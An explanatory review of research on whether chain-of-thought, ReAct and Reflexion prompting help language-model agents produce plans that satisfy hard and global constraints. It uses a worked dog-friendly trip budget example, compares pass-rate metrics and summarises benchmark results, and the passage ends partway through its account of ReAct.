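# Whether chain-of-thought, ReAct and Reflexion prompting improve language-model agents on tasks with hard constraints

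## Hard constraints, language-model agents and how success is counted

Chain-of-thought, ReAct and Reflexion, which date from 2022 and 2023, are ways of prompting a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to improve its work without retraining it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, traces most agent designs in current benchmarks back to tool use, ReAct's loop and Reflexion's self-critique. Whether the strategies help depends a good deal on the task. A trip plan, staff rota or delivery schedule has to meet several requirements at once, and it fails if it misses any of them.

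A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text available to it when it answers. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of trip-planning tasks, describes the weights as an agent's long-term memory and the context as its short-term memory. Prompting changes the context but not the weights. A worked example, a search result or a note about an earlier mistake can alter the answer, but the next conversation starts without it unless someone adds it again.

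A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a database search. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the model's next step.

Chain-of-thought prompting uses worked examples or an instruction to get the model to write intermediate reasoning before its answer. In ReAct, the model alternates between writing thoughts and taking actions, and after each action it receives text from the environment, called an observation. In Reflexion, the model writes an account of a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The baseline for all three is direct prompting, which asks for the answer with no instruction to reason, act or reflect.

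### What makes a constraint hard or global

Computer scientists have a standard description for tasks with many requirements, the constraint satisfaction problem. In *Variables and Constraints*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence (2023), David Poole and Alan Mackworth define such a problem by its variables (the choices to make), a domain for each variable (the options for that choice) and a set of constraints, each of which allows some combinations of options and forbids others. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. The number of possible combinations is the product of the numbers of options, so it grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, though solvers can exploit the structure of many practical problems.

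A hard constraint is a requirement that an answer must meet to count at all. Rossi, van Beek and Walsh (2006), in *Constraint Programming*, class preferences as soft constraints, which are desirable but not required. A travel plan is worse but still usable if the hotel lacks the garden a traveller would prefer, but it is unusable if the hotel doesn't accept the traveller's dog. TravelPlanner uses "hard constraint" more narrowly, for needs that the user states, such as a budget or a cuisine, and classes a hotel's minimum stay as "commonsense". Both kinds are hard in the ordinary sense, because a plan that breaks either one fails.

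Some constraints apply to one choice at a time, such as a requirement that the hotel accept dogs, which can be checked against the hotel's rules. A global constraint, such as a total budget, depends on several choices together, so checking one purchase isn't enough to tell whether the whole trip will fit. Rossi and colleagues admit that their field has no clear definition of the term, though specialists tend to use it for a constraint over many variables that has its own efficient solving procedure. The looser sense matters for agents, and Xie and colleagues use it for budgets and minimum stays. They argue that these constraints are difficult for language models because a model writes its plan from start to finish, while meeting a global constraint requires foreseeing how each early choice will affect later ones.

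### A trip with one solution

For example, a traveller with a dog is planning a three-day trip, with both nights in the same hotel, and can spend at most $600. Return transport costs $300 by plane or $160 by car, and meals cost $180 in total. Hotel A costs $90 a night, allows pets and has a three-night minimum. Hotel B costs $130 a night, allows pets and has no minimum. Hotel C costs $80 a night, bans pets and has no minimum. Two transport options and three hotels make six combinations.

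| Plan | Transport + hotel + meals | Within $600 | Dog allowed | Minimum stay met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, hotel A | 300 + 180 + 180 = $660 | no | yes | no |
| Fly, hotel B | 300 + 260 + 180 = $740 | no | yes | yes |
| Fly, hotel C | 300 + 160 + 180 = $640 | no | no | yes |
| Drive, hotel A | 160 + 180 + 180 = $520 | yes | yes | no |
| Drive, hotel B | 160 + 260 + 180 = $600 | yes | yes | yes |
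| Drive, hotel C | 160 + 160 + 180 = $500 | yes | no | yes |

Only driving with hotel B works, and it uses the budget to the last dollar.

The difficulty appears when a planner makes the choices one at a time. Booking the flight breaks no constraint, but the flight and meals cost $480, which leaves $60 a night for a room, and the cheapest room costs $80. The planner can then succeed only by undoing the booking. Rossi and colleagues attribute many dead ends in search to partial choices like this one, which satisfy every constraint that applies so far but cannot be extended to a full solution.

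Choosing the cheapest hotel, C, also rules out success, because it bans the dog. The next cheapest, hotel A, fails because of its minimum stay. The planner therefore has to save on transport to meet the tight budget, even though saving on the room seems sensible. The minimum stay is a simple check on hotel A here because the length of the trip is fixed. It becomes a global constraint on a tour of several cities, where the planner also decides how many nights to spend in each.

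### Counting partial and complete success

Suppose an agent answers six requests for this trip and returns each of the six combinations once. Its scores would differ widely across the measures that Xie and colleagues defined for TravelPlanner.

- Micro pass rate = constraints met, added up over all plans ÷ constraints that applied, added up over all plans
- Macro pass rate = plans that met every constraint in a given group ÷ all plans
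- Final pass rate = plans that met every constraint of every kind ÷ all plans

Let m(c, p) be 1 if plan p meets constraint c and 0 if it does not. The micro rate adds up these marks. The macro and final rates first multiply the marks within each plan, so a single 0 makes the plan's score 0, and then add up the plans' scores.

The plans pass eleven of the eighteen checks in the table, for a micro rate of 61%. Under TravelPlanner's grouping, the budget and the pet rule are the user's needs. Two of the six plans meet both, so the macro rate for that group is 33%. The minimum stay is its own group, with a macro rate of 67%. The final rate is one in six, or 17%.

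The traveller cares only about the final rate. The micro rate is useful for diagnosis because it separates an agent whose plans narrowly miss from one whose plans are nonsense. But a strategy can raise the micro rate without changing the final rate, if the additional constraints it satisfies are in plans that still violate others.

Metrics with similar names can also be calculated differently. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calculates the share of items met in each task and then averages those shares, so a task with few items counts as much as one with many. If one plan meets both of its two constraints and another meets four of eight, the micro rate, which pools all the constraints, is 60%, while the task-by-task average is 75%.

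### Why joint success falls so quickly

If a plan has k constraints and the agent meets each with probability p, independently of the rest, it meets all of them with probability pᵏ. An agent that meets each constraint 95% of the time will therefore produce a fully correct plan about 60% of the time with ten constraints and 36% of the time with twenty. To get 90% of ten-constraint plans fully correct, it would need to meet each constraint almost 99% of the time.

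The independence assumption ignores whether failures occur in the same plans. With ten constraints each met 95% of the time, the share of plans that meet all ten could be as high as 95%, if all the failures occurred in the same few plans, or as low as 50%, if every failure occurred in a different plan. In the dog trip, the failures are spread out. Half of the combinations meet the budget, two-thirds meet the pet rule and two-thirds meet the minimum stay, which would give a 22% success rate if the constraints were independent. Only 17% succeed, because the two unsuitable hotels break different rules.

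In measurements so far, language models have met all their constraints together more often than the formula predicts. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, conversations with one to three formatting rules. Every model did better than independence predicts, by about 3 points with two rules and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to tasks that are hard in every respect, which makes failures cluster. Average success still fell from 33.4% with one rule to 12.5% with three, while the success rate for individual rules barely changed. In a second set of tasks, mostly about things like tone or persona, models met 90.6% of the individual items but completed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks, which had 6.8 items on average.

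Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to twelve constraints on a single text and found that failures within a response were nearly independent. Failures that did occur together mostly had a common cause. For instance, a wrong sentence count fails every constraint that depends on the number of sentences. With eight constraints, the models met about 41% of them individually and all eight only 5.7% of the time. The second figure is far higher than 0.41⁸, which is less than 0.1%, but both figures pool models of very unequal strength, and pooling alone can produce such a gap. If one model meets each constraint with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.1, their average is 0.4, but they meet all eight 2.9% of the time on average, more than forty times 0.4⁸. A pooled micro rate is therefore a poor basis for estimating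 a final rate.

The value of p may also change as constraints are added. Vasileva found that each added constraint cut the individual rate to about 92% of its previous level, but Xu and colleagues saw no such decline over their shorter range. Both studies tested constraints on the form and wording of a text. In coding, *SWE-IF* (2025) reports a similar fall, with most advanced models scoring below 50 on tasks with three or more instructions. Constraints on a plan often draw on the same money and nights, so the clustering that helped in these tests may be weaker in planning.

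### What a fair comparison needs

A difference in final pass rate between two strategies is informative only if little else differs. Both strategies have to be tested with the same model, because a difference between models could also change the pass rate.

The strategies being compared also have to have the same information. An agent that can look up hotel prices will beat a model that must guess them, however the agent reasons. Xie and colleagues handled this with a setting in which every strategy starts with the necessary details about the destinations and only has to plan.

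Attempts and computation are harder to equalise. If each independent try succeeds with probability s, at least one of N tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. At s = 20%, five tries give 67%. A retry method can therefore look effective even if what the model writes between tries is useless, provided that something recognises a correct answer. In practice, retries gain less than the formula predicts because models repeat their mistakes. When Vasileva gave three models five tries at each task and counted a task as solved if any try succeeded, the largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 that independent tries would have produced. The natural control for Reflexion is the same number of plain retries, judged by the same evaluator.

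Gains from letting a model write more can also be mistaken for gains from a better method. Vasileva compared an instruction to plan first with a control that had the same allowance of tokens, the units in which models read and write text. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger allowance alone raised the number of constraints at which success fell below half from three to five. The planning instruction brought no consistent gain across the three models tested.

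*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made the general case for comparing methods at equal budgets, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its baseline sampled many chain-of-thought answers to each question and took the most common one. With up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, this baseline matched or beat Reflexion and a method in which several copies of a model debate, and Reflexion did worst. Those models are old now, and voting suits questions with one short answer better than itineraries, which are rarely identical. The argument for equal budgets has held up better. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) made it a rule for systems of several communicating agents, requiring that a gain be credited only against a baseline that used at least as much of the declared resources. Of 123 comparisons in which such a system had beaten a single pass by one model, 53 showed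 no gain once the baseline could draw several samples.

Token use often cannot be matched exactly between methods, because agents choose their actions as they go and use different amounts from task to task. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) therefore caps the number of steps instead. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matches the amount of thinking requested from each system, because counts of the tokens actually used were unreliable. Elaborate methods can still win under such approximate matching. *EvoMAS* (2026), which generates teams of agents by evolutionary search, still led single-agent methods by 7.7 points on a software-repair benchmark, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, after those methods received a comparable token budget.

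## Chain-of-thought: reasoning written before the answer

Chain-of-thought is the simplest of the three strategies, because it involves no actions or retries.

### Two ways to prompt for reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the few-shot version, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Developers already included solved problems in prompts, but usually gave only the question and the answer. Wei and colleagues added the reasoning in between. For a travel budget, one example might read: "A room costs $90 a night and meals cost $180 in total. What do two nights with meals cost? Two nights cost 2 × $90 = $180. Adding meals gives $180 + $180 = $360. The answer is $360." The user's question comes after several such examples, and the model tends to continue in the same pattern.

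Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their zero-shot prompt is just the question followed by a fixed sentence: "A room costs $90 a night and meals cost $180 in total. What do two nights with meals cost? Let's think step by step." After the model writes its reasoning, a second prompt repeats everything so far and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which makes the final answer easy to extract. The same fixed sentence can be used for any task. Worked examples take more effort to write, but they can demonstrate a method for a particular kind of problem.

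The early successes were in arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues list results for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, scored 17.9% with examples that gave only answers and 56.9% with examples that included reasoning. A version of GPT-3 scored 10.4% with no examples, 40.7% with the added sentence "Let's think step by step", and 48.7% with eight examples that included reasoning.

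Wei and colleagues found no gains in models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. They also found little or no gain on problems that take only one step, and Kojima and colleagues saw no improvement on commonsense questions. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of one model's failed attempts at GSM8K, they found that 46% had almost correct reasoning, with a minor slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. If a travel plan uses its whole budget, one such slip can put it over the limit.

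### Why written steps can help

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the results of the one before it, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it produces a token. A model that answers immediately must finish its work within that limit. If it writes down an intermediate result first, it can use that result as input and gets another pass through all its layers. In the budget example, once the model has written "$180" for the room, only one addition remains.

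Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens help regardless of their content by having models write a row of dots, as long as the equation needed for the problem, in place of the reasoning. This did about as well as the baseline, and so did writing the reasoning after the answer. To help, the steps therefore had to contain something useful and come before the answer. However, the wording of an instruction may also have an effect. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports improvements in models without built-in reasoning when the prompt tells them to answer immediately and then justify the answer. The justification comes too late to change the answer, so the improvement would have to come from the instruction's effect on the answer.

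Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) work out how much written steps can add in principle in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that a circuit can solve with the same number of layers however long the input gets. With T written steps, it can do the work of any circuit with T gates, provided that the transformer's width grows slowly with the input.

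Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks that suit each case. A one-layer network can do a simple form of addition without writing any steps, because the parts of the sum can be worked out in parallel. Another task was to track the result of many successive shuffles, where each shuffle acts on the outcome of the last. Shallow networks failed at this when they had to answer directly, but succeeded when they wrote out steps.

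The number of reasoning steps also affects what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little. With a number of steps proportional to the length itself, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and moves among a fixed set of states. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These results assume a slightly modified transformer and some widely believed conjectures about computation.

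Horn-clause satisfiability becomes solvable this way. The problem is to decide whether a set of rules such as "if the trip lasts two nights, hotel A is out" can all hold together, and a solver can apply the rules one after another until nothing new follows. Checking a finished trip plan against its constraints also becomes possible. Finding a plan is harder in general because constraint satisfaction is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Unless such a method exists, no polynomial number of reasoning steps is enough for every constraint problem.

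All of this concerns what a transformer could do with the right weights. It doesn't show that training produces those weights, or that a prompt gets a model to use them.

### Reasoning through the dog trip

In the trip with the dog, the traveller has $600 for two nights. Suppose a model starts with the flight. Its reasoning would need to go roughly like this:

1. The flight costs $300 and meals cost $180, which leaves $120, or $60 a night.
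2. The cheapest room costs $80, so flying is impossible.
3. Driving costs $160, which leaves $260 after meals, or $130 a night.
4. Hotel C bans the dog and hotel A requires three nights. Hotel B costs exactly $130 and has neither problem.

The second step decides the outcome. A model that writes the plan directly has to rule out the flight before it writes the first line. With chain-of-thought, it can propose the flight, find that it leads to no workable plan, and try something else before writing the final plan.

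The model can't erase what it has written, though. The flight stays in its context, so the model has to write that it can't fly and then keep to that. A conventional constraint solver records its choices and undoes them automatically, but the prompt "Let's think step by step" doesn't guarantee that a model will do the same. It could pick the flight and hotel C, correctly add up $640 and never compare the total with the budget. Worked examples may not help either if each one goes straight to the right answer without showing any backtracking.

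### Blocksworld and the value of a specific method

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested how far a demonstrated method carries over to new problems. They used Blocksworld, a standard planning task in which a planner moves labelled blocks one at a time until they match a target arrangement. A program checks that every move is legal and that the final arrangement is right, and accuracy is the share of plans that pass both checks.

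Stechly and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from general to narrow. The most general was the zero-shot sentence. The next applied to any planning problem in a standard format, and its examples listed the state before each move, why the move was legal, and the state afterwards. The third gave a method for any Blocksworld problem, putting every block on the table and then rebuilding. The fourth covered only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The narrowest covered only stacks in alphabetical order.

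The next test compared prompts on 261 of the single-stack problems. These need very little reasoning, because the planner just finds the bottom block and adds the others in the order given.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each move | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
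| Method for all of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Method for single stacks | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The zero-shot sentence added less than two points for every model. Examples that justified each move made two of the three models worse, even though those examples demonstrated the kind of checking a planner needs. The large gains came from prompts that contained a method for solving the problem. The reasoning in those prompts mattered, since GPT-4 Turbo reached 40.6% when the single-stack examples included the method with the solutions, but 18% when they gave only the solutions.

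Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought helps only when the prompt is extremely specific to the problem, but their table supports a weaker claim. The prompt describing a method for all of Blocksworld did almost as well as the prompt for single-stack problems with both GPT models, and better with Claude 3 Opus.

Their evidence on larger problems is stronger. The examples covered stacks of two and three blocks, and the tests used three to twenty. Accuracy fell steeply as blocks were added, and the prompts stopped helping beyond a handful of blocks, although the same method works for a stack of any height. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one lowered the language models' scores.

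One possible explanation is that small errors accumulate, as in the pᵏ formula for joint success. Stechly and colleagues tested this on a separate task, simplifying long arithmetic expressions made of single digits. Five models solved all 118 possible one-step problems when given them individually. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy still collapsed on long expressions, so Stechly and colleagues argue that the model had failed to learn the procedure. But long expressions also require the model to find the right pair of brackets and copy the rest correctly. The one-step problems don't test either skill, so errors in those steps could still accumulate.

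Two other tasks gave contrasting results. GPT-4 Turbo tracked whether a coin was heads up through a series of flips with over 90% accuracy until the series reached 31 steps. When the model had to join the last letter of each word in a list, chain-of-thought stopped improving accuracy on long lists, but it still brought the answers closer to correct, with the right letters in the wrong order or number. In a planning task, that kind of improvement might show up only in the micro pass rate.

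The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models trained to reason at length do far better on Blocksworld. The comparison between prompts is less dated. Asking a model for steps and describing a working method to it are different interventions, though both are called chain-of-thought.

### Following several instructions at once

In Blocksworld, the reasoning is about the constraints themselves. A user may also set constraints that have little to do with the reasoning, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chain-of-thought helps models meet such constraints in *When Thinking Fails*. They ran 15 models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with constraints that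 can depend on one another, so that failing one automatically fails others.

Chain-of-thought lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. The table gives a selection of the scores, first without the instruction to reason and then with it.

| Model | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 → 59.0 | 55.8 → 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 → 77.3 | 66.8 → 60.2 |
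| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 → 56.4 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 → 79.5 | 67.5 → 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 → 84.3 | 71.2 → 71.1 |

The drop in scores varied widely across models, and some of the strongest models barely changed. The scores average the share of constraints each response met, so they don't measure how often a response met every constraint.

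Li, Yu and colleagues examined more than 1,500 cases to see where reasoning made a difference. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a format for structured data), and with precise wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and neglected simple requirements like a word limit, or when it added something seemingly helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

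They then looked for a cause in the models' attention, which is how a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They used GPT-4o to mark the words that expressed each constraint, and measured how much attention those words received while a model wrote its answer. The words usually received less attention after chain-of-thought. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model they examined closely, the drop was larger on average when reasoning made the result worse.

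Some of that drop in attention is expected, since attention weights add up to one and a long stretch of reasoning leaves less for the rest of the context. Dilution alone doesn't explain why the drop was larger in the failures. But the analysis is correlational, because Li, Yu and colleagues didn't restore the attention and test whether compliance returned.

They tried to limit the damage by using reasoning selectively. For each model, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether reasoning would help with a given instruction. On IFEval, this raised Llama 3 8B's score from 59.0 to 69.7, still below the 75.2 it scored without reasoning. Most of the other models also scored higher without reasoning than with the classifier, so on this benchmark it was usually better never to ask for reasoning.

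### Whether longer reasoning lowers compliance

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models trained to reason at length. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one, two or three constraints on the response, such as a length limit, a required keyword or a fixed closing phrase. "Hard accuracy" is the share of responses that meet every constraint, whether or not the mathematics is right. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 50.7%. Even fewer responses both met every constraint and solved the problem.

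Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell as reasoning got longer in the three models they examined for this. Problem difficulty could explain the pattern, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning and the models also complied less on them. The researchers tested the effect of length more directly by adding the word "Wait" each time a small DeepSeek model was about to stop, to make it continue. The share of constraints met fell steadily as they went from two additions to eight.

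They also trained the same model further with different limits on response length. Hard accuracy was 19.1% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and 14.3% with a limit of 8,000, while accuracy on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.7% to 39.8%. Compliance did not fall steadily between those limits, and was slightly higher at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000.

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Repeating the constraints takes little compute, so a planning agent could also be given the traveller's requirements again just before it writes the itinerary. It is unknown whether this would also reduce the share of problems the agent solves.

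Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance. The two results may be compatible, because distance may matter only when it is large. Fu and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response, while most of the models Li, Yu and colleagues tested were ordinary ones responding to a prompt.

Neither study provides much evidence about constraints that the reasoning is meant to satisfy. Working through a geometry problem doesn't help keep commas out of the answer, whereas adding up hotel prices is how a planner checks whether a trip fits the budget. A travel request can contain both kinds of constraint, such as a spending limit and a required itinerary format, and reasoning could help with the first while hurting the second.

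### Prompts that list the rules and prescribe a check

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of more than 100 papers and also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought brought large benefits mainly on tasks involving mathematics or logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. Fitting a trip to a budget involves both, so this broader evidence gives some reason to expect gains when the constraints are what makes a task difficult.

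*PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable figures for a constraint problem. It used the N-Queens puzzle, which requires placing N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Seven open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters had to place the last queen on boards of up to twelve by twelve. Their average accuracy was 37.4% with a basic prompt and 90.0% with a detailed one. The detailed prompt increased response time by 56%.

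The detailed prompt added a list of the three rules, a procedure for checking a candidate square against every queen on the board, worked examples, and a required answer format. Xu, Yu and colleagues removed each in turn.

| Prompt | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion | 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 83.8% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Without checking procedure | 58.9% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Without list of rules | 65.4% | 85.2% | 91.8% |
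| Without worked examples | 72.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| Without answer format | 79.2% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| Basic prompt | 24.3% | 45.2% | 57.8% |

The checking procedure mattered most for all three models. The four additions also overlap in what they provide. For the largest model, the losses from removing each one alone add up to 15.7 points, but removing all four together lowers the score by 38.6. A model can presumably work out the rules from the examples or the procedure when the list is missing.

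The comparison is an unfair test of chain-of-thought. The basic prompt omitted the puzzle's rules, so part of the gain comes from telling the model the rules. It also left the answer format open, and for the smaller models up to 35% of errors under basic prompting were replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Most importantly, no model was given the rules with a plain "think step by step", so the experiment can't show how much the checking procedure helps beyond reasoning in general.

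The puzzle is also much easier than it sounds. The queens already on the board occupy all but one of the columns, so the model only has to find the empty one, without searching or backtracking. Xu, Yu and colleagues classify 80% of the errors as diagonal violations and only 13% as column violations, which is odd because every wrong column already contains a queen. The labels make sense only if errors that broke both rules were counted as diagonal. A four-by-four board has just two solutions, so the worked examples for that size may have given away some of the test answers, but that can't explain the 79.4% average on twelve-by-twelve boards.

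*PRIME* also reports 93.8% across 86 algorithmic tasks, but that figure is for a trained system with separate agents that propose steps, check them and backtrack.

The Blocksworld experiment includes the comparison missing here. The zero-shot sentence raised GPT-4's score from 3.8% to 5.0%, and a prompt with a method for the whole domain raised it to 51.3%. Together, the two studies suggest that a good part of the benefit in constraint problems comes from the prompt writer's knowledge of how to solve them. For the dog trip, an equivalent prompt would state the budget, the pet rule and the minimum stay, and tell the model to test each of the six combinations against all three. That is easy to write for six combinations, but a tour of several cities has far too many to list. Its prompt would need a search method, and the gains in Blocksworld disappeared on problems that needed one.

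### What the instruction still adds

Many newer models write out their steps without being told to, because their training data contains so much step-by-step reasoning. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how much the classic prompts still help on GSM8K. They used three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

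| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The sentence added 14.1 points for Llama but only 2.3 each for Qwen and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics. In a sample that Pushkin and colleagues print, Llama gave a wrong answer first and then wrote reasoning to justify it, which the sentence discourages. Worked examples from the dataset lowered the scores of Mathstral and Qwen. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to the effort of imitating an unfamiliar style. Examples that the models had written themselves lowered scores much less or raised them slightly.

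Other studies also suggest smaller gains. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Models with built-in reasoning gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. On logic puzzles in *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026), the zero-shot sentence moved ordinary models only part of the way towards the standards of modern logic, while models trained to reason shifted further.

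None of these studies measured plans with several hard constraints, and arithmetic scores near 90% leave little room for improvement. But they do change how to interpret a comparison between chain-of-thought and direct prompting. In 2022, a model that received only the question usually gave only an answer, so the difference between the two prompts measured the value of written reasoning. A newer model may reason under both prompts. If chain-of-thought then appears to add nothing to a trip plan, the reasoning may not help, or the baseline may already include it. An experimenter can tell which only by reading the outputs or by making the baseline answer immediately.

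## ReAct: alternating thoughts, actions and observations

A model using chain-of-thought alone can draw only on its context and weights. If hotel A's three-night minimum is in neither, the model can't discover it by reasoning. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", lets the model look things up between thoughts. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *ReAct* and tested it mainly with PaLM 540B, a Google model also used in the early chain-of-thought experiments.

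### The loop step by step

Yao and colleagues start from an ordinary agent. At step t, the agent's context cₜ contains every observation o and every action a so far, ending with the latest observation:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent chooses its next action from a set A with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). For a travel agent, A might contain searching for hotels, looking up a hotel's rules and submitting a plan. ReAct enlarges this set:

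Â = A ∪ L

L is the set of all possible pieces of text. When the agent chooses an action from A, the environment responds with an observation. When it chooses a piece of text from L, called a thought, the environment doesn't change and the agent receives no new information. The thought is added to the context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). A thought can therefore help only by affecting what the model writes later. The loop ends when the model chooses a finishing action or reaches a limit on steps.

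The original version taught the model this pattern through a few examples, in which people solved sample tasks and wrote their thoughts alongside their actions. The question-answering examples had a thought before every action. In longer tasks with dozens of actions, thoughts appeared only occasionally, and the model decided when to write one.

In the trip with the dog, suppose the agent knows the $600 budget, the two nights and the $180 for meals, but has to look up everything else. A successful run might go like this:

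| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need transport prices before I choose a hotel. | Search transport | Plane $300, car $160 |
| 2 | Driving leaves $260 after meals, or $130 a night. | Search hotels that accept dogs | A $90, B $130 |
| 3 | A is cheaper, but I should check its rules. | Look up hotel A | Three-night minimum |
| 4 | We are staying two nights, so A is out. B just fits. | Look up hotel B | No minimum stay |
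| 5 | 160 + 260 + 180 = 600, which is within budget. | Submit: drive, hotel B | |

The third observation changes the plan. Without it, the agent would have had every reason to choose hotel A, at a total of $520.

### What an observation can reveal

Observations help with constraints by supplying missing facts, such as the minimum stay, and by showing when the environment has rejected an action. If the agent had tried to book hotel A for two nights, the booking system would have rejected the request, and the agent could have tried another hotel.

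Suppose the agent books the flight first. The booking system accepts the payment and returns an accurate confirmation, but the traveller can no longer afford any of the rooms. A later hotel search would return the room prices, but the agent would still have to subtract the airfare from the budget itself to discover the problem. If the ticket is non-refundable, it would then be too late to get the money back.

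*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal model of agents that covers ReAct. The model divides the state of the environment into a log of the interaction, which the agent can read in full, and a database, which it can see only through its tools. The dead end after the flight follows from the budget, the fare, the room prices and the length of the stay taken together, and neither the log nor the database has an entry for it. Unless someone builds a tool that calculates it, the agent has to work it out in a thought.

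### Questions and claims about Wikipedia

Yao and colleagues first tested ReAct on two factual datasets. HotpotQA contains questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. FEVER contains claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia. The model received only the question or claim, and it could search for a page by name, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these tools weak so that the model would have to reason to find the right page.

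The ReAct paper made its other prompts by deleting parts of the ReAct examples. Deleting the thoughts gave an act-only prompt, and deleting the actions and observations gave a chain-of-thought prompt. The paper also tested self-consistency by sampling 21 chain-of-thought answers and taking the most common one.

| PaLM 540B | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
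| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Act-only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if it found no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if the answers disagreed | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct scored about two points higher on each task than acting without thoughts. On HotpotQA, however, it scored lower than both chain-of-thought, which couldn't look anything up, and answering directly. Methods that combined ReAct with chain-of-thought scored highest.

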